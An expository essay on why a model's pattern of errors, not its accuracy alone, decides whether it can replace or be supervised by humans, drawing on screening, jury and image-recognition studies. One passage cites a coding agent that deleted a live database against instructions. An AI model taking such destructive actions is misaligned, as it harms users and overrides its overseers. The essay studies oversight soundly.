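# How a model's pattern of errors bears on whether it may replace human judgement

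## What does an accuracy figure leave out?

Machine-learning models are programs that derive their rules from examples, and they now do work that used to rest on human judgement. They read mammograms and chest X-rays, match faces, drive cars, rank job applicants and label text for researchers. Anyone adopting such a model has to decide whether it should replace human judgement in all cases, replace it in some cases, or take the place of one judge among several. The argument for replacement usually relies on aggregate accuracy, the share of all test cases a decision-maker gets right, with every case counted equally. If the model scores as high as people do, replacing them appears harmless.

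A model that is as accurate as a person may still be unfit to replace that person's judgement. The two can fail on different cases and different people, and some failures do far more damage than others. A decision-maker's error pattern is which cases it gets wrong, in what way, for whom and with what consequences. Aggregate accuracy contains almost none of this information.

### Four outcomes behind one number

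Many of these decisions come down to yes or no, which leaves four possible outcomes. A model reading mammograms can flag a cancer that is there (a true positive) or flag a healthy woman (a false positive). It can clear a healthy woman (a true negative) or clear a woman who has cancer (a false negative). Accuracy lumps the two kinds of right answer together. Sensitivity and specificity keep them apart:

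- Sensitivity = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives), the share of the ill whom the test finds.
- Specificity = true negatives ÷ (true negatives + false positives), the share of the healthy whom it correctly clears.

If *p* is the share of cases that have the condition, then accuracy = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × specificity. When the condition is rare, accuracy depends almost entirely on specificity. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses a skin cancer app with an advertised accuracy of 99.8%. Melanoma is so rare that a program that answered "no melanoma" for everybody could score about as well across the whole population while missing every case.

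Real models can come close to this. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to spot enlarged hearts on chest X-rays and tested it on 22,281 images. Its accuracy was 87% and its specificity 94%, but its sensitivity was only 47%, so it missed more than half of the enlarged hearts. From these figures, it works out that roughly 15% of the images showed the condition, so a program that cleared every image would have been about 85% accurate, two points below the model.

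The same test also produces a different mix of errors in different settings. *Targeted test evaluation* (Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Among 100 patients, it produces on average 5 false positives and 5 false negatives if 50 are ill, but 9 false positives and 1 false negative if 10 are ill.

Averaging over people similarly hides how errors are distributed among them. Suppose a model is right on 96.3% of cases for 95% of people and on 70% for the other 5%. Its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 96.3% + 0.05 × 70%, or about 95%, the same as that of a model that is right 95% of the time for everyone. With one decision each for 10,000 people, both models make about 500 errors, but 150 of the first model's errors fall on a group of 500 people, who are about eight times as likely as everyone else to get a wrong decision.

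### Five properties of an error pattern

An accuracy figure is an average, so it leaves out which cases the model gets wrong, which groups of people bear the errors, how severe the errors are, who else would have made them, and how predictable they are.

An accuracy figure leaves out which cases a model gets right. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares an older and a newer release of a program that scores mammograms from 1 to 10. The newer release improved only on cancers that screening already caught, giving the top score to 93.5% of them, against 87.1% for the older one. For interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds after a clear result, the newer release gave the top score to 44.5%, against 45.0% for the older one.

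An overall accuracy figure can hide differences between groups. The chest X-ray model was right on 91% of images from patients under 60 and 84% from older ones. Researchers can find such gaps by measuring performance separately for each group or type of case, which they call disaggregated evaluation. Accuracy can also mislead within a group. Bissoto and colleagues used an algorithm to cluster the images by their visual and model features. In one cluster, mostly men with a high body-mass index, the model's accuracy was 89%, above its average, but its sensitivity, the share of positive cases it detected, was 10%, give or take 10 points. Whether a gap between groups should prevent a model from replacing human judgement is a separate dispute.

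An accuracy score leaves out how severe each error is. It counts a formatting slip and a deleted file as one failure each. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) raise this problem for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by operating other software. They cite a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database against instructions. They score safety by multiplying the probability that an agent breaks a constraint by the average harm when it does. They keep this score out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still have a good average. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) likewise describes agent failures as mostly benign with a few catastrophic ones. One remedy in medicine is to weight errors by severity, for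 instance by counting a missed melanoma as fifty needless referrals. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that any such weight assumes a patient's death can be traded against clinic time, which some people reject. Plain accuracy has the same problem, because it weights the two errors equally.

An accuracy figure leaves out whether a model makes the same errors as the people it might replace. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography system on 115,973 past screens from the British National Health Service, with 39 months of follow-up. The system flagged 25% of the interval cancers, which the original screening had let through. It repeated the human result on the other 75%, though some of those tumours may not have been visible to anyone. It also made new errors, missing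 about 9% of the cancers that the screening services did find. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, tied one sense of trust in a model to which examples it gets right, not just how many. Researchers measure the overlap as error consistency, which is how much more often two decision-makers are both right or both wrong on the same cases than would be expected from their accuracies alone.

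Two agents with the same accuracy can differ in how predictable their failures are. Suppose each attempts 100 tasks many times over and succeeds half the time. One always completes the same 50 tasks and always fails the other 50, while the other has an even chance on every task. Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference by averaging (2*p* − 1)² over tasks, where *p* is now the success rate on a single task. The steady agent scores 1 and the erratic one scores 0. An employer can keep the steady agent away from the tasks it fails, but has to check everything the erratic one does unless the agent's stated confidence reliably drops before a failure. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, add two things to look for: persistent patterns in a system's bad outputs, and outputs that flip after a small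 change in the input. The Google mammography system shows such a pattern. It recalled 10.9% of women imaged on one newer type of machine and 6.3% on its predecessor, a gap that a clinic can correct for once it knows about it.

### Forms of replacement

How much each property matters depends on the job the model takes over. The model may make the decision alone, handle the easy cases and leave the rest to people, or serve as one of two readers. It may also label data that feeds a statistic or another model, without deciding anything about any one person.

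Breast screening has tried most of these. In many countries two readers examine each mammogram and a panel settles disagreements. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of 105,915 women in which software sent low- and intermediate-risk examinations to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, with the software's markings as support. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the field, this approach found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 under standard double reading, with 44% less reading work. In another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist and a model found 1.04 times as many cancers as the usual two radiologists, and the model alone found 0.98 times as many. The reviewers calculate a pooled figure for the prospective studies but advise against using it because the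 studies addressed different questions. That seems right, since a good result when software sorts examinations is weak evidence that it could make the decision alone.

A test's value depends on its role. Korevaar and colleagues describe a test with a sensitivity of 99.9% and a specificity of 30%. If 10,000 people take it and 1,000 of them are ill, it misses one ill person, clears 2,700 healthy people and wrongly flags the other 6,300, for an accuracy of 37%. Declaring everyone healthy without testing would be 90% accurate. Yet the test is valuable as a sorting step, because it spares 2,700 healthy people further examination and misses only one ill person. As the sole basis for deciding on surgery, it would be disastrous. When a test replaces an existing one, Korevaar and colleagues say sensitivity and specificity should generally both be at least as good as before.

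With two readers, the effect of an error depends on the rule for combining their answers. *Addressing the need for economic modelling* distinguishes an "OR" rule, under which either reader's alarm is enough, from an "AND" rule, which needs both. Suppose each reader misses 20% of cancers. Under an OR rule, the pair misses only 4% if their misses are unrelated, but still 20% if they always miss the same ones. So whether a second reader makes the same errors as the first matters a great deal, perhaps more than the second reader's own accuracy. When Kelly and colleagues simulated the model as second reader, the person and the model together caught 231 cancers that two people had missed and missed 40 that two people had caught. Total reading time fell by 32%, although the panel had 60% more reads to do. When the model is the second reader, most of its false alarms take up the panel's time, but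 if it were the sole reader, each one would call a healthy woman back to the clinic.

When a model labels data, the direction of its errors matters more than any single error. If it wrongly marks 50 posts as hostile and wrongly clears 50 others, the count of hostile posts is still exactly right, but errors that lean one way would distort it. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) examines a related use, in which models supply research data in place of human participants. It cites work by Krsteski and colleagues, who found that model-made data alone left a bias of 24% to 86% in estimates about a population, and that correction with a small human sample brought the bias below 5%. This method could not repair decisions that a model makes alone about individuals, because correcting an average does nothing for a person whom the model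 judged wrongly.

### Compared with which human?

People who do the same job differ a lot, so whether a model is "as good as a human" depends on which humans it is compared with. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) object that claims of human-level performance reduce this variation to a single point and depend on whom the researchers happened to recruit. According to *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, one program for reading mammograms outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists. It therefore beat the typical radiologist, but about two in five did at least as well.

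Researchers use very different human baselines. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of skill at designing experiments, recruited 24 experienced researchers. At least two attempted each task and only the best attempt was kept, so the baseline also rises with the number of people who try. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models on chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part and what qualified them, since "expert" alone could describe people with very different qualifications.

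A panel's decision is another possible baseline. Kelly and colleagues chose the first reader as their main comparison because they considered this the fairest stand-in for a typical reader. The model recalled 6.5% of women and the first readers 5.5%. But patients receive the service's final decision, and the services recalled 4.0%. The model still had higher sensitivity than the consensus, and its specificity stayed within the margin of five percentage points that the study had fixed in advance. However, its recall rate was 2.5 percentage points above the services' rate, compared with 1 point above the first readers'.

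The same choice is open in British transport policy. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a government consultation on driverless cars, lists three possible standards that the Law Commissions, the official advisers on law reform, had put forward: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. The average includes people who are drunk, distracted or tired, so a car could beat it and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person. The government proposes the competent and careful driver. In general, it is sensible to start by comparing a model with whoever would otherwise have made the decision. This doesn't fully settle the choice, because a self-driving taxi may replace a careful professional on one trip and a drunk driver on the next.

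### When people wrote the answer key

All these figures depend on ground truth, the answer that a test counts as correct. It can come from later facts, such as a cancer that appears within three years, or only from other people's judgement, and the choice can greatly change the result. The Google system had a sensitivity of 54.1% when measured against every cancer that emerged in 39 months, but 91.3% on the same screens when measured only against cancers found at screening. The second measure leaves out every cancer that the human readers missed, so it inflates the model's sensitivity and automatically gives the screening service a sensitivity of 100%.

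For many tasks, no later fact shows which answer was right, so an apparent model error may be a human one. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) re-examined image-recognition tests and found that 42% to 48% of the errors counted against the five most accurate models were on images with a suspect label. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts audited six physics tests and traced 63% of the error cases they checked to faults in the tests, such as wrong reference solutions and ambiguous questions. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reviewed Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many disciplines. After reviewers repaired the items with a faulty question or answer, models scored 30 to 40 points higher on those items.

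Wrong labels distort accuracy figures more as models improve, because the models make fewer real errors while the wrong labels remain. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which covers the task of identifying a word's meaning in a sentence, observes that when the leading systems score within a point of one another, the few percent of human labels that are wrong start to determine how the systems rank.

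A developer still can't assume that every disagreement is the annotator's fault, because a suspect label doesn't make the model's answer right. The usual way of looking for bad labels also favors the model. People recheck the items where the model and the label disagree, which can raise the model's score but never lower it, and they skip the items where both give the same wrong answer. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* suggests also having people review a random sample of the items that nobody had flagged, which would partly correct this bias.

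## Is anything lost if a model errs only where people err?

A model that repeats people's mistakes and makes none of its own looks like a safe substitute for them. Lipton argued for this when he asked what trust means in the common claim that people must understand how a model works before they can trust it. If trust means confidence that the model performs well, a high enough test score is enough. But trust can also mean feeling comfortable about giving up control, and then it matters which examples the model gets right. Lipton concluded that there is "no expected cost of relinquishing control" if the model tends to go wrong where people also go wrong and is usually right where they are right. If it goes wrong on cases that people get right, there may always be an advantage in keeping people to supervise it.

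In a later version of the essay, in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, Lipton makes the stricter assumption that the model errs only on the kinds of input where people also err. A model that merely tends to err where people do can still make some errors that people would not, and those are the ones a supervisor could catch.

Whether anything is lost also depends on the alternative. Replacing people who work alone with a model that is at least as accurate loses nothing on average, whichever cases the model gets wrong. The overlap between its errors and people's starts to matter when the alternative is the same model with a person supervising it.

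### Four kinds of case

If a person and a model judge the same cases, each case falls into one of four cells:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | Both right | Only the person right (Ω) |
| Person wrong | Only the model right (R) | Both wrong |

Ω is the share of all cases that only the person gets right, and R is the share that only the model gets right. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, call Ω the opportunity, because the person's answer would correct a model error. They call R the risk, because the person's answer would replace a correct answer with a wrong one. If *B* is the share that both get right, the person's accuracy is *B* + Ω and the model's is *B* + R, so replacing the person with the model changes accuracy by R − Ω. The two accuracy figures give this difference but not the size of either share.

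Routing means deciding case by case whose answer to use. A perfect router picks the right answer whenever either the person or the model has it, so its accuracy is *B* + R + Ω, which is the model's accuracy plus Ω. A supervisor who only chooses between the two answers can't add more than Ω to the model's accuracy.

If people get 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions right and a model gets 920 right, the model's 80 errors might all be among the 100 cases that people get wrong (nested errors), or none of them might be (disjoint errors).

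| Decisions out of 1,000 | Nested errors | Disjoint errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 900 | 820 |
| Only the person right (Ω) | 0 | 80 |
| Only the model right (R) | 20 | 100 |
| Both wrong | 80 | 0 |
| Right after replacement | 920 | 920 |
| Right with a perfect router | 920 | 1,000 |

Replacement raises accuracy by two points whether the errors are nested or disjoint. If they are nested, everyone who would have received a right decision from a person still receives one, and a supervisor could not improve on the model's decisions. If they are disjoint, 80 people get a wrong decision where a person would have made the right one, and supervision could in principle correct all 80.

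If the errors were independent, a real pair would be much closer to the disjoint case than to the nested one. Ω would be 0.90 × 0.08 = 7.2% and R would be 0.92 × 0.10 = 9.2%, with both parties wrong on only 0.8% of cases. Shi and colleagues show that any overlap beyond chance reduces Ω and R by the same amount. In the nested case both are wrong on 8% of decisions, 7.2 points more than chance would produce, so Ω falls to 0 and R to 2%. Two accurate decision-makers therefore have nested errors only if something strongly links their mistakes. Without a measurement, it is safer to assume that a person could still correct some of the model's errors.

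Measurements support this. Shi and colleagues collected answers to 3,957 questions that come up in overseeing AI systems, such as whether a model is lying or a plan is unsafe. Committees of three online raters were right on 62.5% and Anthropic's model Sonnet on 65.3%. Only the committees were right on 12.7% (Ω) and only Sonnet on 15.5% (R), so a perfect router would have reached 78.0%. Ω and R are probably higher here than on many other tasks, because the researchers kept only tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%.

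A model can be much more accurate than people and still err where they are right. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), a pair of language models and a panel of 48 experts judged 89 pitches for management research. The models were right on 62.9%, 21 points better than the experts' majority vote, yet on 14.6% the experts were right and the models wrong. In jury selection, the models came closer to erring only where people did. Murthy, Krishnamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning*, had three professional jury consultants and two models predict the verdicts of 137 mock jurors from questionnaires. The consultants' majority vote was right on 69.3% and the better model on 81.8%, and there were comparatively few jurors whom the consultants read correctly and both models misread. Either model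 on its own may have misread more of the jurors whom the consultants read correctly.

### When supervision beats the model alone

Suppose a person judges each case first, then sees the model's answer and settles any disagreement. Where the two agree, the answer stands, so cases that both get wrong stay wrong. Let *a* be the chance that the person sticks with their own answer when they alone are right, and *b* the chance that they switch to the model's answer when it alone is right. Accuracy with supervision is then *B* + Ω·*a* + R·*b*, against *B* + R for the model alone. Supervision wins when

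Ω·*a* > R·(1 − *b*).

The left side is the share of cases where the person corrects the model, and the right side is the share where the person replaces the model's correct answer with a wrong one. With nested errors the left side is zero, so supervision can't improve on the model's accuracy. A supervisor who always defers will match the model, and one who defers in only 90% of disagreements will get two fewer decisions right per 1,000. This is the formal version of Lipton's claim that nothing is lost by giving up control.

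If the person is equally good at both kinds of disagreement, so that *a* = *b*, the condition becomes *a* > R/(Ω + R). For the disjoint errors above, that is 10/18, or about 56%. Settling disagreements by coin toss would give 910 right decisions, fewer than the model's 920, while choosing correctly 70% of the time would give 946. That gain of 26 right decisions takes 1,000 human judgements, so it may still not be worth the wages. The threshold also rises as the model's lead over the person grows. It is 55% for Shi and colleagues' questions and 71% for the research pitches.

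A supervisor can miss most of the model's errors and still help, because the chance of correcting an error can be higher than the chance of spoiling a correct answer. With disjoint errors, a supervisor who corrects a fifth of the 80 errors and spoils 5% of the 100 correct answers makes 16 corrections and 5 new mistakes.

A supervisor does need some ability to tell the two kinds of disagreement apart. Without it, the person sticks with their own answer equally often in both, so *a* = 1 − *b*, and the condition reduces to Ω > R, which is false whenever the model is more accurate than the person. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same result for yes-or-no decisions in which the person sees the model's advice from the start. In its example, the model is right 70% of the time and the person follows 70% of its advice. If the person chooses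 at random which advice to follow, the expected accuracy is 58%. The best possible choices would give 100% and the worst 40%, so how often people follow a model is a poor measure of how well they supervise it.

However, a person who overrides a model too often is certain to reduce accuracy. If the model is right on 92% of yes-or-no decisions, overrides can correct at most 8% of all decisions, so a person who overrides more than 16% must spoil more answers than they fix.

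*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly. People often fail to do this. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), they overrode correct advice on 20.8% of trials and incorrect advice on only 9.7%.

### What the supervisor would have to know

A perfect router sets a generous ceiling, because it requires knowing who is right. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes a more realistic one, the best result achievable from the information in the two recommendations. The gap between the two ceilings depends on the direction of the errors. Suppose the 1,000 decisions are mammograms and all the disjoint errors are missed cancers. Recalling every woman flagged by either the person or the model would then give a perfect score, without anyone having to know in advance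 which of them to believe. But if each party's errors split evenly between misses and false alarms, a disagreement no longer shows who is right. Someone who sees only the two answers should then side with the model every time, and will score 92%.

To judge when to rely on a model, users need to know something about the case. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that trust in a model's correctness should rest on whether users can see the patterns that separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that does no better than chance overall could still be useful to someone who knew which types of case it handled reliably.

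In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) prove that, in their framework, combining human and algorithmic judgement can achieve a lower error than either alone, which is called complementarity, only if each party is better than the other on some type of case. In their hypothetical example, doctors grade the severity of a disease and are off by 0.75 grades on average, while an algorithm is off by 0.5. Patient records come in two equally common types, and the doctors do worse than the algorithm on one and better on the other. If the doctors mostly trust themselves on the type where they are worse and mostly trust the algorithm on the type where it is worse, the combined error is 0.79, worse than either alone. If they mostly trust the better party on each type, it falls to 0.53. If the two parties' strengths also differ more, with the same averages and the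 same weights on each party's judgement, it falls to 0.45, better than either alone.

They also show why it isn't enough for people and models to struggle with the same type of case. In another of their examples, the doctors and the algorithm both do worse on the first type of record. On the second, the doctors are off by only 0.02 grades and the algorithm by 0.47, so the doctors have a lot to contribute. Lipton's argument therefore also depends on its other clause, that the model is accurate wherever people are.

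An organisation that wants to remove people from a decision should therefore prefer a model that errs only where they err. If it intends to keep them, it should prefer a model that errs elsewhere. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) finds that, for a person who makes ideal use of a model, any overlap in what the two know reduces what the model adds. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, find that when one party tends to be right where the other is wrong, a decision-maker can adopt strategies that guarantee a gain from using both.

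### Shared errors can be unjust or severe

Lipton's own example of misplaced trust is a model that forecasts crime to help police decide where to patrol. The model may forecast accurately and still carry over racial bias from its training data and perpetuate a cycle of over-policing and imprisonment in some neighbourhoods. Officers who planned patrols by hand might make the same mistakes, but it seems odd to say that nothing is lost by automating those mistakes.

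The best reply is that the argument only compares the model with people. If people would also have made every wrong decision the model makes, replacing them adds no new injustice. Blaming the model for the old injustice confuses whether it may replace people with whether anyone should make the decision in this way. I think this reply works for the first question, but it leaves the second open. It also assumes that the table records the injustice as an error. If the ground truth is arrests, a forecast that sends more officers to an over-policed neighbourhood can count as correct for both the person and the model. The case then sits in the "both right" cell, and data on overlap will not reveal the problem.

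Ω and R also leave out the severity of errors, because they count every case equally. Suppose that in the disjoint example each error that only a person makes does 1 unit of harm, and each error that only the model makes does 5. The model alone then causes 80 × 5 = 400 units of harm, against 100 for people alone, though it is two points more accurate. The supervisor who tosses a coin reduces the model's harm to 40 × 5 + 50 × 1 = 250 units, while lowering its accuracy by a point. In general, replacement reduces harm only if R times the average harm of the errors that only the person makes exceeds Ω times the average harm of the errors that only the model makes.

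Shi and colleagues' results show why the weights matter. When an AI system helped raters, their accuracy on detailed unsafe plans fell from 89.7% to 81.2% or 84.9%, depending on the kind of help, while their accuracy on safe plans rose. Approving an unsafe plan will usually do more damage than rejecting a safe one, so average accuracy over all plans could hide a change for the worse.

There is a good answer to Lipton's argument when the decision is yes-or-no and the errors are nested. Whenever the model is wrong, the person would have given the same wrong answer, so the model can't do more harm, whatever weights anyone chooses. Weighting becomes a problem only once Ω is above zero. This defence fails when there are more than two possible answers. A dermatologist might mistake a melanoma for a different skin cancer and still remove it, while a model calls it a harmless mole. Both are wrong,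 but only the model's error leaves the tumour in place. For such decisions, people need to compare the wrong answers and their consequences as well as count who was right.

### Some human errors are luck

Some human errors belong to particular kinds of case, and Lipton writes about regions where people make mistakes as if all errors did. But a tired radiologist can also miss a tumour that she would have seen the day before. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) notes that human judgements are often inconsistent, to a degree that varies with how predictable the task is.

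This can make Ω look more useful than it is. Suppose the person and the model both have to guess on 160 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, because those cases are so unclear, and get all the others right. Each will be right on about 920. On the unclear cases, the person alone will be right about 40 times, the model alone about 40 times, and both will be wrong about 40 times. Ω is then 4% and a perfect router would score 96%, but nobody could build that router, because neither the person nor the model has any information the other lacks. If they guessed again, different cases would fall into each group.

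Random human errors can also be a reason to supervise a model. If a person errs at random on a tenth of every kind of case, there is no particular kind of case where people err and to which the model's mistakes could be confined. Of 80 cases that the model always gets wrong, the person will get about 72 right on any given day. A supervisor who knew where the model fails could rely on human judgement in those cases, even though the model is more accurate overall.

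To tell luck from knowledge, researchers can ask several people about the same cases, or ask the same person again. If most people are right about a case that the model got wrong, they probably know something useful. If they split evenly on a yes-or-no case, they may just be guessing. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, similarly distinguishes information that judges have and an algorithm lacks from the inconsistency and noise in judges' decisions. The information is a reason to keep a judge involved, and the noise is a reason to want the algorithm.

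The number of people matters too, because voting cancels out some individual mistakes. Shi and colleagues found that one of their unassisted panels had about seven answers per question because of early data, while the panels with AI help had about three. The larger panel voted more accurately, which made the help look harmful when it wasn't, so they removed the extra data. For the same reason, Ω measured against a committee may overstate what a single supervisor could add.

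Chance errors in the answer key can make judges seem to share more mistakes than they do. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared three AI judges with human votes on which of two responses was better. All three disagreed with the vote in 15.8% of 2,351 comparisons, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements had been independent. But each vote came from one user, and if that user preferred the worse response, every competent judge would disagree with the vote. A person and a model can seem to share errors for the same reason.

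### Overlap can change after the test

A table from past cases may not describe future ones, especially if the model changes what happens to people. Lipton recounts Caruana and colleagues' description of a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. These patients had died less often in the hospital records because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A doctor who rated them as high risk would therefore have looked wrong on the test data and the model right, and these disagreements would have raised R. If a hospital then used the model to decide who needed urgent care, those patients could lose the treatment that had protected them. The doctor would then be right and the model wrong, so the same disagreements would count towards Ω.

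Knowledge of where people do better may not transfer to new tasks either. Shi and colleagues took patterns of where people outperformed AI from an earlier study and told a language model to use them to route each question to a person or the AI. Across eight sets of questions, the routed answers were on average about one point less accurate than the AI's alone and 15 points less accurate than a perfect router's. The rules raised accuracy by about five points on a set about lies and lowered it by about seven on one about cultural knowledge. With only eight sets, the average is uncertain, but the rules clearly didn't work everywhere.

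Measurements of overlap are also noisy. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) concludes that the gap between people and image-recognition models is probably real, but that the usual measure of shared errors isn't stable enough to rank the models. Rare errors are even harder to measure. If a test of 1,000 cases finds none on which only the person is right, the true Ω could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence. At that rate, a service that makes a million decisions a year would make 3,000 errors that a person would have avoided.

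A defender of Lipton's argument can fairly answer that new conditions can make any test result unreliable, including the human accuracy figures, and that this is a reason to keep measuring after the model replaces people. An organisation could have people judge a random sample of cases without seeing the model's answers, and keep updating Ω and R. It would also need reliable records of how those cases turned out. In the pneumonia example, a doctor's second opinion would show that the doctor and the model disagree about patients with asthma, but the hospital would learn which was right only by following what happened to those patients under the new rules.

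## Do models and people make the same mistakes?

Ω is the share of cases that only the person gets right, and it limits how much a person supervising a model can improve on the model's results. It depends on how accurate each of them is and on whether their errors fall on the same cases. Error consistency (κ) measures that overlap separately from accuracy. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced κ to compare image-recognition programs with people. It is adapted from Cohen's kappa, an older measure of how well two raters agree.

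The calculation has three steps:

1. Observed agreement is the share of cases on which both judges are right or both are wrong. It equals 1 − Ω − R, where R is the share that only the model gets right.
2. Expected agreement is what two judges with the same accuracies would reach if their errors were independent. For accuracies *p* and *q*, it is *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).
3. κ = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected).

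A κ of 1 means the judges are right and wrong on exactly the same cases, and a κ of 0 means they overlap no more than expected by chance. A negative κ means each tends to be right where the other is wrong.

Correcting for chance matters most when both judges are accurate. Two independent judges who are each right on 95% of cases agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of them, so raw agreement mostly reflects accuracy. If a radiologist and a model with those accuracies agreed on 92% of scans, κ would be only 0.16.

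In the earlier examples of 1,000 decisions, people were right on 90% and the model on 92%:

| | Nested errors | Disjoint errors |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 98.0% | 82.0% |
| Expected agreement | 83.6% | 83.6% |
| κ | 0.88 | −0.10 |

Agreement on 82% of decisions is slightly less than chance would produce. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* interprets intermediate values of κ as rates of copying. For two equally accurate judges, a κ of 0.4 is what would result if one copied the other on 40% of cases and judged the rest independently.

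### What κ can't show

The nested errors give a κ of 0.88 instead of 1 because κ can reach 1 only if both judges are equally accurate. The maximum falls quickly as their accuracies diverge. Suppose people are right on 90% of cases and a model on 99%, and people also get wrong every case the model gets wrong. Ω is zero, so no correct decisions are lost when the model takes over, yet κ is only 0.17. A model can therefore look less human simply because it is more accurate, so anyone deciding whether to replace people needs Ω as well as κ.

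κ is also noisy. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* found that even with 400 cases, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap that earlier research had reported between people and machines. It recommends at least 1,000 cases, with accuracies near 75% and no higher than 90%. Many of the decisions that organisations want to automate are easier than that, so they would need much larger samples.

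κ counts two judges as agreeing whenever both are wrong, even if their answers differ, so it misses the difference between the two wrong diagnoses in the earlier melanoma example. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (2024) proposed a second measure, misclassification agreement, which is how often two judges choose the same wrong answer on cases that both get wrong. Judges can score high on one measure and low on the other. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) found that when images had very little contrast, people and models largely failed on the same ones but gave different wrong answers. With one kind of warping, they shared fairly few failures, but when both failed on the same image, they often gave the same wrong answer.

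Similar errors don't prove similar reasoning either. Two sorting algorithms can produce identical lists by different procedures, as Geirhos and colleagues note, so they treat overlapping errors as necessary for a shared strategy but not sufficient. Convolutional networks, long the standard type of image-recognition model, may be an example. Earlier research found that they rely heavily on texture, while people rely more on shape. Xu and colleagues found that these networks still made fairly human-like errors on mildly distorted images, possibly because texture and shape usually indicate the same object. When the distortion was severe, κ between these networks and people fell close to zero for some kinds of image. κ may therefore be high on ordinary cases but low on unusual ones.

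### Evidence from image recognition

Most of the evidence comes from vision, where researchers can show people and models the same images and know what each image depicts. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 convolutional networks with ten people, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories. Each picture in one set of 1,280 combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. For this set, κ averaged 0.33 between two people and 0.07 between a person and ResNet-50, a standard network. It also averaged 0.07 between a person and CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the visual system of primates. The highest κ between CORnet-S and any person was below the lowest κ between two people.

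In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) extended the comparison to 52 models and 90 observers. The observers made 85,120 judgements across 17 sets of images, including sketches, silhouettes and pictures with added noise. The best models were at least as accurate as people on most sets, but overall, people's errors still overlapped more with one another's than with any model's. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million images and their accompanying text, came close to human error patterns on sketches.

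Models trained on much of the internet have probably seen many noisy and blurred pictures, so good results on such pictures may not show that the models can handle something new. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed six artificial distortions that rarely occur online, such as rebuilding a picture from tiles of other pictures. They collected 11,400 judgements from 19 observers and tested 58 models. The average observer was right on 47.0% of images, the best observer on 55.2% and the best model on 67.5%. They report κ between models and people as 0.15 to 0.45 in one part of the paper and 0 to 0.4 in another.

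Li and colleagues conclude that the models now succeed by using superhuman strategies, which very likely include relying on background details when the object is hidden. The accuracy figures fit this explanation. On pictures covered with small patches of other images, the best model was right on 53.4% and the best observer on 35.7%. The κ values are weaker evidence because only one person judged each picture, so the study can't show how closely two people's errors would match. Without that comparison, a κ of 0.45 could mean that the best-matched models err much as people do, since it is higher than the average between two people on the texture-and-shape pictures in 2020.

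In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) studied Gestalt grouping, the way people see separate marks or partial shapes as wholes. They gave 45 models 80 silhouettes for which ten people's answers were already public, so they could compare model-to-human κ with human-to-human κ. The human observers were right on 71.9% of the silhouettes, and κ between two of them averaged 0.49. Individual pairs ranged from 0.15 to 0.81, so there is no single human pattern for a model to match. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the observers, but only four reached the average human-to-human κ: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

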